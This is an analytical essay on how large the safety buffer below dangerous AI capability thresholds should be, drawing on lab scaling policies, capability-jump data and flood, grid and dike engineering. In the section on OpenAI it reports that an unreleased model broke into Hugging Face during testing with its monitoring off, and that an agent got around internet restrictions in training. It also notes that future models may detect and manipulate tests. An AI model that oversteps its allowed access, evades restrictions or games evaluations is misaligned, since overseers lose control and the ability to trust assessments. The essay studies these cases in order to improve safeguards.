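A tester who gives each model ten attempts would almost certainly see no successes from the first model and have a 71% chance of seeing none from the second. The third model would average two successes and the fourth would average four. The tester might report a sudden new ability, although the failure rate per step had been falling steadily.

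This would make it easier to set a safety margin. Harm comes from completed attacks, so the sudden rise in the last column is a real rise in danger, but a developer who measures success per step can predict roughly when it will happen. AISI reports the average number of steps completed, which gives this kind of partial credit.

The calculation fails if one step is different from the rest. Suppose a model completes 31 of an attack's 32 steps every time but doesn't know the trick that the remaining one requires. Its average success rate across the steps is 97%, but it never completes the attack. If the next model works out the trick, that average rises by only three points, while success on the whole attack goes from 0 to 100%. Zero Energy may have been a test of this sort, since the models had to devise new techniques to get through it, and the results went from no successes to all successes.

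Later work suggests that chance in training can also produce jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained the same small models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks the models fell into two groups, one that learned the skill and one that didn't, and the share that learned it grew gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump instead. That jump would be real for the model in question, which is a problem for developers because they normally can't afford to train a large model many times to see how often it acquires a dangerous skill.

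The choice of scale can change which of two steps looks bigger. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules a player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, it scored the best model at 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. The second gain is slightly larger in percentage points, but the first is much larger in odds (the ratio of success to failure), which rose by a factor of about 86 and then by a factor of about 4.

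Neither scale would have helped in March. No score had yet exceeded 0.5%, so a buffer of twice the largest step so far would have been at most one percentage point. The Foundation also tested GPT-6 Astra on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory, and the score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%. Changing how the model was run therefore raised its score by 37 points without any new training, and a developer who had tested it only the first way would have underestimated its ability.

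At least one recent jump also shows up outside tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Scoring rules can't explain that number. It partly reflects how many people were searching, since Anthropic had given partner organisations early access to find and fix bugs, but they are very unlikely to have found so many without a large improvement in the tools.

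### Jumps in older technologies

If AI's own record is too short, a developer could look at other technologies. AI Impacts, a research group, searched history for sudden progress, partly to judge how likely it is in AI. It measured each jump by how many years the same gain would have taken on the previous trend.

Grace (2020) reports on 37 technological trends, in which ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once and five more brought between ten and a hundred years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) counts another 53 events that were smaller or less certain. Some details of the historical data are shaky, but in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace says she would be surprised if further work added more than three events to the ten or removed more than three.

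Ten events in 37 trends may overstate how common discontinuities are, because AI Impacts didn't choose its trends at random. *A prior for technological discontinuities* explains that the search began with cases people had suggested because they looked discontinuous. That post takes a different list of 50 technologies and finds big discontinuities in 12. If a third of those survived closer study, four of the 50 (8%) would have a jump of the largest kind, and the post suggests that even this may be too high.

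These are also rates per technology, often over a very long history. If the 37 trends covered a hundred years each on average, fifteen jumps of at least ten years' progress would come to about one every 250 years in any one trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* likewise concludes that jumps of more than about ten years' progress are rare. But it excludes cases where a measure first rises from zero, and a dangerous ability that no earlier model had would be such a case.

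AI Impacts, though, counted jumps worth at least ten years of progress. Even if jumps that large almost never happen, a model that arrives a year early could use up a developer's whole buffer. On Epoch AI's index, o1-preview was about six months ahead of the old trend when it appeared, and o1 was about 17 months ahead. At the old rate of 6 points a year, a ten-year jump would be 60 points, while the index rose by only about 36 points between GPT-4 and the record of June 2026.

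## How are buffers below dangerous AI capabilities set, and have they held?

The best-known numerical buffer below a dangerous level of AI ability equalled only about eight months of progress at recent rates, and the company that set it dropped the number after 13 months. Developers have since relied mostly on judgement. In 2026, OpenAI's models went from one level of cyber danger to the next in about seven months, which was a hard test of that judgement.

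### Why the warning has to come early

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer requires stronger safeguards. Good tests for dangerous abilities take a lot of work, so developers run them only at intervals, and a model can cross a threshold between tests. To prevent this, a developer can set a warning level below the threshold.

Suppose a model scores just under the warning level. It can improve for a whole interval before anybody tests it again, and a bit more while the testers finish and the managers decide what to do. If the safeguards aren't ready and training continues, it improves further while engineers build them. These gains multiply, so the warning level has to lie below the threshold by a factor of at least

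$$B = I\times T\times S,$$

where $I$ is the growth between tests, $T$ the growth during testing and deciding, and $S$ the growth while the safeguards are unfinished.

Anthropic (2023) set a sixfold buffer in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It measured growth in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. It would test after every fourfold increase, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. With $I=4$ and $B=6$, effective compute could grow 1.5 times during the tests without exceeding the buffer. Anthropic could leave out $S$ because it promised to pause training if the safeguards weren't ready. If it had planned to keep training while it built them, and effective compute had grown another fourfold in that time, it would have needed a buffer of 24.

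Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in compute between the warning level and the danger threshold, but nobody could check whether it had met that aim. No model had reached the threshold, so nobody knew how much compute that would take.

Anthropic also had a procedure for false alarms. If a model reached the warning level but further analysis showed it was not close to dangerous, Anthropic would write new tests and continue training. This is sensible, because a warning that always goes off is useless. But each false alarm raises the warning level, and Anthropic's own employees decide what counts as a false alarm, even though the company wants to continue training.

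### What replaced the numbers

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024. It explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) that the science of testing was too immature to determine precisely how large a buffer should be. It kept the fourfold interval between tests but lengthened the three-month interval to six months, because the shorter cycle had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over quality.

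In place of the buffer, Anthropic required a written case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), if Anthropic can't make the case, it has to act as though the model has passed the threshold. This is a strength, because uncertainty then leads to more caution. However, the case only has to show that a model is unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely available ways of improving finished models. The case can therefore ignore surprising advances, which a buffer is most useful for. Anthropic said it had included some headroom for improvements to finished models, and that their size was very hard to estimate.

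Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February 2026, dropped the compute interval and the numerical buffer between the warning and the danger. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining what its models can do and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it grows about two to four times in three to six months, so the new interval is no longer than the old one.

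The promise to pause is also much narrower. Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model when it has a clear lead over its competitors, and when all the relevant competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe. It argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace. That may be right, but the narrower promise brings $S$ back into the formula, because a company that might keep training while its safeguards are unfinished needs a larger buffer than one that will stop. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from April, adds that the company might pause in other situations too, which is reassuring but doesn't commit it to doing so.

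Google DeepMind and OpenAI made similar changes. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 revision instead described an "alert threshold", a test score at which a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. The company could test more often or move the alert threshold if progress made its buffer too small. This closely follows the formula's logic, but outsiders can't tell whether the alert threshold is low enough without published numbers.

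OpenAI had the shortest interval between tests. In its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, it planned to test whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version ties testing mainly to planned releases and other significant changes. Under this version, which has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

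### Six times is about eight months

To convert a buffer into time, a developer needs the growth rate of effective compute. If training compute grows 5 times a year and better algorithms contribute a factor of 3, effective compute grows 15 times a year. At a yearly growth factor $G$, a buffer of $B$ lasts

$$12\times\frac{\ln B}{\ln G}\ \text{months}.$$

The first row of this table uses growth rates that Anthropic gives as an illustration in its policy:

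| Pace of progress | Growth in a year | Fourfold interval | Sixfold buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 3×, algorithms 3× | 9× | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| Compute 5×, algorithms 3× | 15× | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
| Compute 5×, algorithms 6× | 30× | 4.9 months | 6.3 months |
| Three years' progress in one | 3,375× | 2.0 months | 2.6 months |

Doubling the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, from 3x to 6x a year, shortens the buffer by only about a fifth, so a developer can be quite wrong about ordinary progress without losing much time.

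These are averages over several generations of models, and a single training run moves much faster. Suppose a new run will use ten times as much compute as the last model, spread evenly over 100 days, and that the last model was just under the warning level. The run matches that model's compute on day 10, reaches four times that amount on day 40, when Anthropic would test it, and reaches six times on day 60, when the buffer ends. In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic hoped to finish full testing and reach a decision within about a month. Testing that began on day 40 could therefore finish around day 70, ten days after the end of the buffer, unless Anthropic stopped the run while it tested.

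The last row of the table concerns AI systems that do AI research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), of the research group Forethought, estimated how much progress could speed up if AI systems did all of this research themselves, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They guessed that better software alone would then have a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of recent progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. If ten years of progress happened in one, a sixfold buffer would last 24 days.

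Much depends on how hard each improvement is to find. Say that each doubling of total past research effort brings $r$ doublings of software efficiency, and that more efficient software means proportionally more AI researchers on the same computers. The time needed for each doubling of efficiency is then the time for the last one multiplied by

$$2^{1/r-1}.$$

If $r$ is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the research force, and progress slows. If $r$ is 1.5, each doubling takes 21% less time than the one before. If a fourfold rise took six months, the next three would take 3.8, 2.4 and 1.5 months. The speedup must eventually end as software approaches some limit, but a developer with a fixed buffer could run out of time long before that.

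The buffer in such a case is too short for a reason that doesn't show up in past data, because almost all the data on algorithmic progress come from years when people did the research.

### Anthropic's check for a doubling

In February 2026, Anthropic defined its threshold for this sort of acceleration as the point where a model could compress two years of the progress made between 2018 and 2024 into one. In April, it replaced this definition with two alternative conditions. Either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress was at least twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, with the automation of research as a plausible cause.

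In Anthropic's illustration, effective compute normally grows 9 times a year. If the rate of progress doubled, two years' growth would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 81 times a year. The sixfold buffer would then last 4.9 months instead of 9.8.

In July, Anthropic made the second condition harder to meet. Progress must now also be twice the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three generations of models without much AI help. For example, Epoch AI's general index has lately risen by about 14 points a year, though Anthropic doesn't say it uses this index. Suppose progress would now slow to 7 points a year without AI help, but AI researchers keep it at 14. That counts as a doubling under the April wording, but the July wording would require the index to rise by 28 points a year, twice its recent rate.

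Anthropic argues that if AI help only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may well continue instead of accelerating. This is mostly right for sizing a buffer, because the buffer lasts just as long if the overall pace hasn't changed. But the April wording might have given an earlier warning, since one would expect heavy dependence on AI researchers shortly before the pace changes. The July wording also uses a past maximum, like the electricity operator's limit, so the threshold for the next alarm rises each time progress speeds up for some other reason, as it did with reasoning models.

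The check could also be too slow. If the pace on Epoch AI's index doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, a model released two months later would be only 2.3 points above the old line, little more than the usual scatter. After six months the gap would be 7 points and hard to miss. But if effective compute had been growing 15-fold a year and its pace doubled too, it would grow 15-fold in those six months, and a sixfold buffer would run out after four. Anthropic's wording allows it to act sooner, on a doubling it expects but has not yet observed, though it would then be relying on a forecast instead of the record.

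### Gains that compute doesn't count

Effective compute is a reasonable yardstick when models improve because developers train them on more data with more computers or better algorithms. Anthropic estimates it by asking how much more compute the old training method would have needed to match the new model's performance. In 2025, Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It accounted for later improvements, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and better tools, by elapsed time because it had no good way to measure them. Anthropic called the whole subject an open research question.

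Improvements made after pretraining have produced some of the largest gains. OpenAI made o1 mainly by adding reinforcement learning, not by pretraining a much larger model. A developer who tested only after a fourfold increase in pretraining compute might not have tested before one of the biggest steps on Epoch AI's index. The software that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 added nothing to its effective compute.

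The calendar rule eventually catches such gains, but it works only if six months of them fit inside the buffer. At the fastest of METR's three growth rates, the length of task that models can complete grows by a factor of 4.2 in six months. That growth could be a small or a large part of the distance to a dangerous ability, depending on the ability.

A measure of general progress can also miss a particular danger. Anthropic's 2025 policy had thresholds for weapons and for AI research, but for cyberattacks Anthropic committed only to continued assessment, because it didn't yet know where a threshold should be. The table of thresholds in version 3.0 has no row for cyberattacks either. Without a defined threshold, a developer can't keep a stated distance below it. A few months after version 3.0, one of Anthropic's own models, Claude Mythos Preview, far exceeded the UK AI Security Institute's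 trends in cyber skills.

### A margin based on past accuracy

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, regulation in places including California, New York and the European Union has built on developers' frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

Measure 4.1 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires a company to define levels of risk, decide in advance which it will accept, and then add a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty. The Code's examples of this uncertainty include improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, safeguards that people get around, and the historical accuracy of similar assessments.

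This covers the right sources of error and is more than most of the companies' own rules now require. But it doesn't specify how large the buffer should be, so the company has to work that out, and a record of past accuracy is a weak basis for doing so.

If a company has made ten assessments that a model was safely below a threshold, and all ten were correct, the reasoning behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 26% on its error rate. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 correct assessments in a row, or 15 to 30 years at one every three to six months. If the company also recorded how far each estimate was from the truth, the next error would have a 1 in 11 chance of being the largest yet, assuming the errors were exchangeable. They probably aren't, because each assessment concerns a more capable model than the last. Anthropic warns that future models may be better at detecting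 and manipulating tests, which would make assessments of them different in kind from earlier ones.

It is also hard to find out which assessments were wrong. Gauge readings eventually show whether a flood forecast was too low, but a company that wrongly concludes that a model can't help build a weapon may find out only if somebody later gets the model to do more, or misuses it. An assessment may go uncontradicted only because nobody has checked it, so the record will make the assessments look more accurate than they are.

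A poor forecasting record is more informative than a good one. The AI Security Institute underestimated progress in AI cyber skills twice within six months, and a forecaster with that record should raise the next estimate and widen the margin. It would be reasonable to ask a company to publish its forecasts before each test so that others can see whether it keeps erring in the same direction.

### From High to Critical in seven months

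OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity capability on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was a precaution. A High model can, for example, automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

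On 7 August, 183 days after the first High model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical. If effective compute was growing 15-fold a year, it had grown about 3.9-fold in that time, slightly less than one of Anthropic's old testing intervals. By 1 September, when OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, it would have grown about 4.7-fold since February. A sixfold buffer would have been just large enough if OpenAI had begun work on the safeguards for a Critical model on the day it released the first High one.

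In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI then required monitoring for its most capable models. The new system examines a model's internal activity at every word or word fragment and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. It adds about 20% to the computing cost. From 7 August, OpenAI applied it whenever Astra used tools, and it later required it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model.

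The company also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted that run on 28 August. On 3 September it began giving Astra to selected customers, but reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group.

At a growth rate of 15 times a year, effective compute increases by only about 11% during a two-week pause. If OpenAI could really add the missing safeguards that quickly, it lacked warning more than time, because nobody had thought this model needed them yet.

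Another pause followed when an agent got around internet restrictions during training on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause in training and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). In August, OpenAI had announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which Constantin dates to December 2023. No post title on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November mentions a new framework, though the posts do include a new cyber product, GPT-6 Cyber.

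### Did the buffers work?

There is a decent case that the buffers held. OpenAI had defined in advance what a Critical model would be, and it recognised that Astra might be one before any customer had access to it. It then stopped some of its training, accepted a 20% computing overhead and restricted the abilities that had caused the alarm, which a company without such a definition might not have done. Nothing in the episode suggests that outsiders used Astra for a catastrophic attack before the safeguards were ready.

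In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could no longer show that the model was below the threshold for helping people with basic training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The model may not have needed these safeguards yet, but a buffer is meant to bring them in early.

The case against the buffer is, first, that the break-in at Hugging Face came in July, before OpenAI's warning about Astra in August. The buffer was supposed to allow for a model being more capable than OpenAI thought, but in July OpenAI had underestimated a model and left the monitoring off for the same reason. The damage also happened during testing, when a rule that requires safeguards before release gives no protection. For a Critical model, OpenAI's own framework requires safeguards earlier.

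The requirements have also changed as models approached them. Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security need not withstand sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the model's weights. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users. Anthropic had earlier downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own to a checkpoint, because it concluded that the ability, at the level it first chose, didn't call for ASL-3. Each change has a plausible reason, and the first thresholds were guesses that needed correcting, but a buffer offers no protection if the company that set it can move the threshold whenever a model gets close.

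The absence of a catastrophe so far should be given little weight. OpenAI has crossed into Critical once, and by the calculation behind the rule of three, one crossing without disaster is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Adding Anthropic's crossing and another like it lowers that bound only to 63%.

The break-in is better evidence because it shows how the protection failed. The levels were useful as alarms and gave OpenAI a reason to stop, but they left too small a buffer, since OpenAI learned how capable its model was from something the model had already done. Constantin reports that Pachocki said, "For AI, you should expect the unexpected." That is good advice, but it is hard to use it to decide how large a buffer should be.

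## What can set a margin when the data cannot?

A planner whose records don't include the dangerous event still has to choose a margin. She can base it on a simulation, a physical limit, a hypothetical disaster, a deliberately pessimistic curve, or a comparison of the costs of protection and disaster. All of these rest on assumptions that she can't fully check against her records. She can also reduce the margin she needs by arranging to react faster.

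### 12,500 years of simulated weather

Ehmele, Kautz and colleagues (2020) point out in *Long-term variance of heavy precipitation across central Europe using a large ensemble* that comprehensive observations of rain and river flow in central Europe mostly cover only the last 50–60 years or less. As an alternative, they assembled LAERTES-EU, a collection of regional climate simulations totalling about 12,500 years of simulated weather. The atmosphere is chaotic, so simulations that start slightly differently soon produce different storms. Together, the simulations show many kinds of weather that the climate of the last century or so could have produced but didn't.

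With 12,500 years of rainfall, a planner can count how often the rain exceeds some amount and divide 12,500 by the count to get the return period, without fitting a tail. A 100-year rainfall should occur about 125 times, enough to estimate its frequency to within about 9%. Even a 1,000-year rainfall should occur about 12 times.

In this collection, Ludwig and colleagues found that rain like that of 14 July 2021 had a return period of 100 to 200 years in the part of western Germany where it fell. Earlier estimates from observations alone had ranged from several hundred to 1,000 years, so the short records had apparently made the rain look several times rarer than it was. (The abstract of their paper states this the wrong way round, but the numbers fit the paper's conclusions.) Comparable rain fell somewhere in central Germany every 10 to 20 years. A national government should give more weight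 to that figure, because it doesn't know where such rain will fall next.

The rain could also have been heavier. It averaged 55 millimetres over 30,000 square kilometres, but one run of the German weather service's forecast had predicted 78. In the simulations, that much rain falls on the area about once in 3,000 years.

All these figures depend on the model simulating rainfall realistically. The original simulations were too wet, and Ehmele and colleagues later corrected them by matching the simulated monthly rainfall distributions to observed ones. This correction makes the figures depend again on the short observed record, which has few extreme values to match. Kelder, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather*, warn that such corrections can create spurious extremes.

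A small error remaining in the corrected model would greatly change the estimated return period. The July rain averaged 78 millimetres over the worst-hit 6,000 square kilometres. In the simulations, that amount has a return period of 100 to 200 years, and 88 millimetres has one of about 500 years. If the corrected model is still 13% too wet, the true return period of the July rain is therefore about 500 years, and much of the disagreement with the observations disappears. An error of that size is quite possible, since a second set of simulations, from a finer version of the same climate model, put the 10-year rainfall about 30% lower than LAERTES-EU did.

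A planner on the Ahr also needs to know about the water in the river, but the simulations cover only rain. Their grid squares are 25 kilometres wide, and the river's whole basin covers only about one and a half of them. When Ludwig and colleagues fed the best available rainfall data for July 2021 into a model of the river, the model's peak flow was about 20% too low. Simulating more weather also won't account for a bridge blocked by caravans unless someone adds bridges and caravans to the model.

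Simulated years can also be used to test methods that work from short records, because the right answer is known. Rischmuller, Poschlod and Sillmann (2026), in *Bayesian hierarchical modelling of intensity-duration-frequency curves using a climate model large ensemble*, treated 2,000 simulated years of rain in southern Germany as the truth and drew short records from them. With 30 years of data, a standard extreme value fit missed the 100-year rainfall by 18.1%. A model that estimated a single tail index from all locations together missed by 8.8%.

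They also found that a common test of a curve's fit to its data was a poor guide to how well the curve predicted extremes. This agrees with the Ahr case, where a curve that matched the measured peaks very well failed badly in the tail.

### Limits from physics and wiring

If a dam's failure would kill many people, engineers often design the dam for the probable maximum flood, the largest flood that could reasonably occur there. They take the greatest storms on record in the surrounding region, imagine them over the dam's catchment, and increase the rain to match the most moisture the air there could hold. Suppose a storm dropped 200 millimetres of rain from air containing 40 millimetres of water, and the air over the catchment could hold 60. The engineers would plan for 300 millimetres of rain. They would also assume that the ground was already wet.

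This method can reveal a danger that the local record lacks, because it also counts storms that missed the valley. But the "maximum" depends on which storms people have recorded, so a greater storm can raise it. The method also assumes that rain increases in proportion to moisture. The limit rises as the climate warms, because air can hold about 7% more moisture for each degree Celsius. In a climate 2 °C warmer, the engineers' 300 millimetres would become about 343. The method also attaches no probability to the result, so engineers can't use it to judge whether the last metre of a dam is worth its price.

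Limits that follow from how something is built are often firmer. The electricity operator has never seen her neighbour's network fail, but its customers can only draw on her network through the connecting line. If a circuit breaker on that line opens at 60 megawatts, the failure can't add more than 60 megawatts to her load. The load on her worst ordinary day is 112 megawatts, so she needs equipment for 172.

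She could also choose the limit herself by setting the breaker to open at 13 megawatts. The total would then stay within the 125 megawatts that her existing equipment can carry, but her neighbour would get much less help in an emergency. She has no data on how often the neighbour's network fails, but she wouldn't need any for this limit to protect her, as long as the breaker worked and nobody built a second line.

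The same reasoning applies to investors who held euros against the Swiss franc in January 2015. Whatever the central bank did, an investor who had paid in full couldn't lose more than he had paid, but one who had borrowed most of the price could.

Some limits are certain but too loose to be useful. For example, the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to a prompt can't exceed 1, but knowing this doesn't help a developer set a safety margin.

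### Disasters on paper

Disaster managers rehearse with invented emergencies to improve their plans. Kelder and colleagues point out that these scenarios are often based on past events, so the exercises may leave out anything unprecedented. A bank that uses a past crisis as its stress period has the same problem.

One way to set a margin is to alter a real event. Kelder and colleagues describe researchers who moved the rain of July 2021 over different parts of the Netherlands. Their own example is Eindhoven, near where the Dutch temperature record first passed 40 °C in July 2019. In a world 2 °C warmer, the same heatwave would have reached up to 45 °C. Climate simulations with high emissions reached 48 °C there near the end of the century, so even a warmer version of the worst known heatwave may not be the worst to plan for.

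Kelder and colleagues note that people respond more readily to a memorable event than to a range of probabilities. A hospital manager who remembers July 2019 can picture the same week five degrees hotter, but each such story covers only one event.

The planner can find other kinds of event by starting from the damage and working backwards. If the operator asks how high the load will go, she will go back to her 250 readings, but if she asks what could bring it to 150, she will probably think of the neighbour's failure and the data centre within an afternoon. Likewise, a bank in 2014 could have written down "the Swiss floor ends" without any price data, because the floor was public policy.

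But a scenario can include the right event and still understate its size. A bank that had imagined the euro falling to 1.10 francs would still have held too small a margin. A scenario also usually has no agreed probability, so the people who would have to pay for the margin can easily dismiss an expensive scenario as far-fetched. And scenarios can't include an event that nobody writing them has thought of.

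### The worst curve nearby

The planner can also be pessimistic by formula. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On Distributionally Robust Extreme Value Analysis*, start with the usual GEV fit to block maxima. Then they consider every distribution within a set distance $\delta$ of the fitted one and report the highest quantile that any of them gives. They measure the distance by the Rényi divergence,

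$$D_\alpha(P,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathrm{E}_Q\!\left[\left(\frac{dP}{dQ}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

Here $Q$ is the fitted distribution, $P$ is an alternative, and $dP/dQ$ is how many times as likely $P$ makes each outcome. The analyst chooses $\alpha$, which must be above 1, and a lower value lets in heavier tails. If the fitted tail index is $\xi$, the worst case has a tail index of

$$\xi^*=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,\xi.$$

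Blanchet and Murthy suggest choosing $\alpha$ so that $\xi^*$ equals the upper end of the confidence interval for $\xi$. They estimate $\delta$ from how far the data lie from the fitted curve.

For $\alpha=2$ the answer has a simple form. If the fitted curve gives probability $q$ to exceeding some level, the worst case gives it

$$p=q+\sqrt{(e^{\delta}-1)\,q(1-q)}.$$

Blanchet and Murthy applied the method to rainfall on the wettest day of each year over 48 years at a place in south-west England, with $\alpha=2$ and $\delta=0.05$. The fitted 100-year rainfall was 99 millimetres, and the worst case was about 132. Under the formula, the worst-case 100-year level equals the fitted curve's 700-year level. The correction is larger for rarer events. It raises a fitted chance of one in a million to about one in 4,400.

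They also built a test that ordinary methods tend to fail. They drew 2,000 values from a very heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, with exponent 1.1, and added 50 to every value above 5, which left no values between 5 and 55. When they fitted GEVs with different block lengths, most of the 95% confidence intervals lay far below the true 99.9% quantile of about 584. The intervals accounted for sampling error, but not for the possibility that a GEV was the wrong distribution for blocks of that length.

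The worst-case bound stayed above the true quantile for every block length, though it was very cautious for blocks of fewer than 45 values. But Blanchet and Murthy set $\xi^*$ to 1 using their knowledge that the distribution had a finite mean, rather than choosing $\alpha$ from the data. This helped the method because 1 is close to the true tail index of 0.91.

The worst case depends heavily on the choice of distance. Many researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the limit of the formula as $\alpha$ approaches 1. The set of alternatives then includes implausibly heavy tails, however small $\delta$ is. For example, around a light-tailed fit with $\xi=0$, the worst case has a tail index of 1, which makes its average infinite.

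The opposite problem arises when the fitted tail index is negative, because none of the alternatives can then exceed the fitted curve's upper limit. The worst-case version would therefore also have ruled out the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave.

On the Ahr, the worst-case flow depends heavily on the settings. The curve fitted to the gauge data alone had a tail index $\xi$ of 0.06 and a 1,000-year flow of 322 cubic metres a second. With the settings from the English rainfall, the worst-case 1,000-year flow would be about 520. But the upper end of the interval for $\xi$ was about 0.30, five times the estimate, so Blanchet and Murthy's rule would set $\alpha$ to 1.25. With $\delta$ still at 0.05, the worst-case flow would then be about 960, close to the flood of 2021. With $\delta$ at 0.01, it would be about 590. The method could have produced a good margin from a bad record, but only if the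 analyst had picked the right $\delta$, and 74 annual peaks give little basis for choosing it.

Instead of using the GEV, Bai, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation*, assume only that beyond some threshold the probability density never rises, or that it falls along a convex curve. They then search for the worst tail that fits this assumption and a few measured quantities, such as the average excess. They report that their bounds are correct more often than those of extreme value theory, but more conservative.

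Assuming only that the density never rises beyond the threshold can be much more conservative than assuming an exponential tail. If the excesses over the threshold average 20, an exponential tail puts 0.7% of them above 100, while a density that never rises can put almost 10% there. But even this mild assumption can be false. If the neighbour's failure brings loads of around 150 megawatts, the operator's density has a second hump there, which a tail that only falls leaves out.

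### How high to build a dike

In February 1953 the North Sea broke through dikes in the south-west of the Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. In 1956 the Dutch mathematician David van Dantzig published a way to calculate how much higher to build. Suppose that after the builders raise a dike by $h$ metres, the sea overtops it with yearly probability $pe^{-\lambda h}$. Each metre costs $k$, a flood does damage $V$, and future losses count for less at a discount rate $\delta$ (not the distance $\delta$ above). The total expected cost is

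$$kh+\frac{V}{\delta}\,pe^{-\lambda h}.$$

This is lowest where another centimetre costs exactly as much as the expected damage it prevents, which gives

$$h=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\lambda pV}{\delta k}.$$

With $\lambda=2$ per metre, $p=0.01$, damage of €10 billion, a discount rate of 4% and a cost of €100 million per metre, the best height is 1.96 metres, and the sea overtops the dike about once in 5,000 years. Doubling the damage raises the best height by only 0.35 metres. Halving $\lambda$ instead, so that the probability of extreme water levels falls more slowly with height, raises it by 1.26 metres.

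A mistake about the tail therefore costs much more than a mistake about the damage. If the builders choose 1.96 metres and the damage is twice what they expected, the total expected cost is about €15 million higher than it had to be. If $\lambda$ is 1 instead of 2, the excess is about €127 million, and the sea overtops the dike about once in 700 years.

Suppose they consider $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=2$ equally likely. These are the total costs in millions of euros:

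| Height | Cost if λ = 2 | Cost if λ = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 m, best for λ = 2 | 246 | 549 | 397 |
| 2.66 m, best on average | 278 | 441 | 360 |
| 3.22 m, best for λ = 1 | 326 | 422 | 374 |

So being unsure about the tail is a reason to build higher. Here it adds 0.70 metres to the height that would be best if $\lambda$ were certainly 2. The most pessimistic height isn't the best choice either. This answers, at least in principle, how much a planner should pay for protection she will probably never need.

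The calculation also depends on the tail staying exponential. Suppose the yearly probability is instead $p/(1+h)^2$, which starts at the same value and at first falls at the same rate, but has a heavy tail. With damage of €100 billion, the best height is 3.1 metres under the exponential tail and 6.9 metres under the heavy tail.

Van Dantzig's method still needs data about rare floods, since somebody has to supply $p$ and $\lambda$, but it shows which guesses deserve the most attention. It also requires a price for the lives of the people who would drown, and a single discount rate for losses over centuries. Its simple form assumes that the sea doesn't rise. If the sea did rise, $p$ would grow every year.

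### Time instead of height

The operator doesn't have to survive every load if she can act before it reaches her limit. Suppose an alarm goes off at 110 megawatts, her equipment fails at 125, and the load is climbing by 1 megawatt a minute. She has 15 minutes. If she can get a few large factories to switch off within ten, she is safe, even though her equipment is no stronger than before. In general, if the distance from the alarm to the harm is $m$ and the danger grows at speed $v$, the response time $R$ has to satisfy

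$$R<\frac{m}{v}.$$

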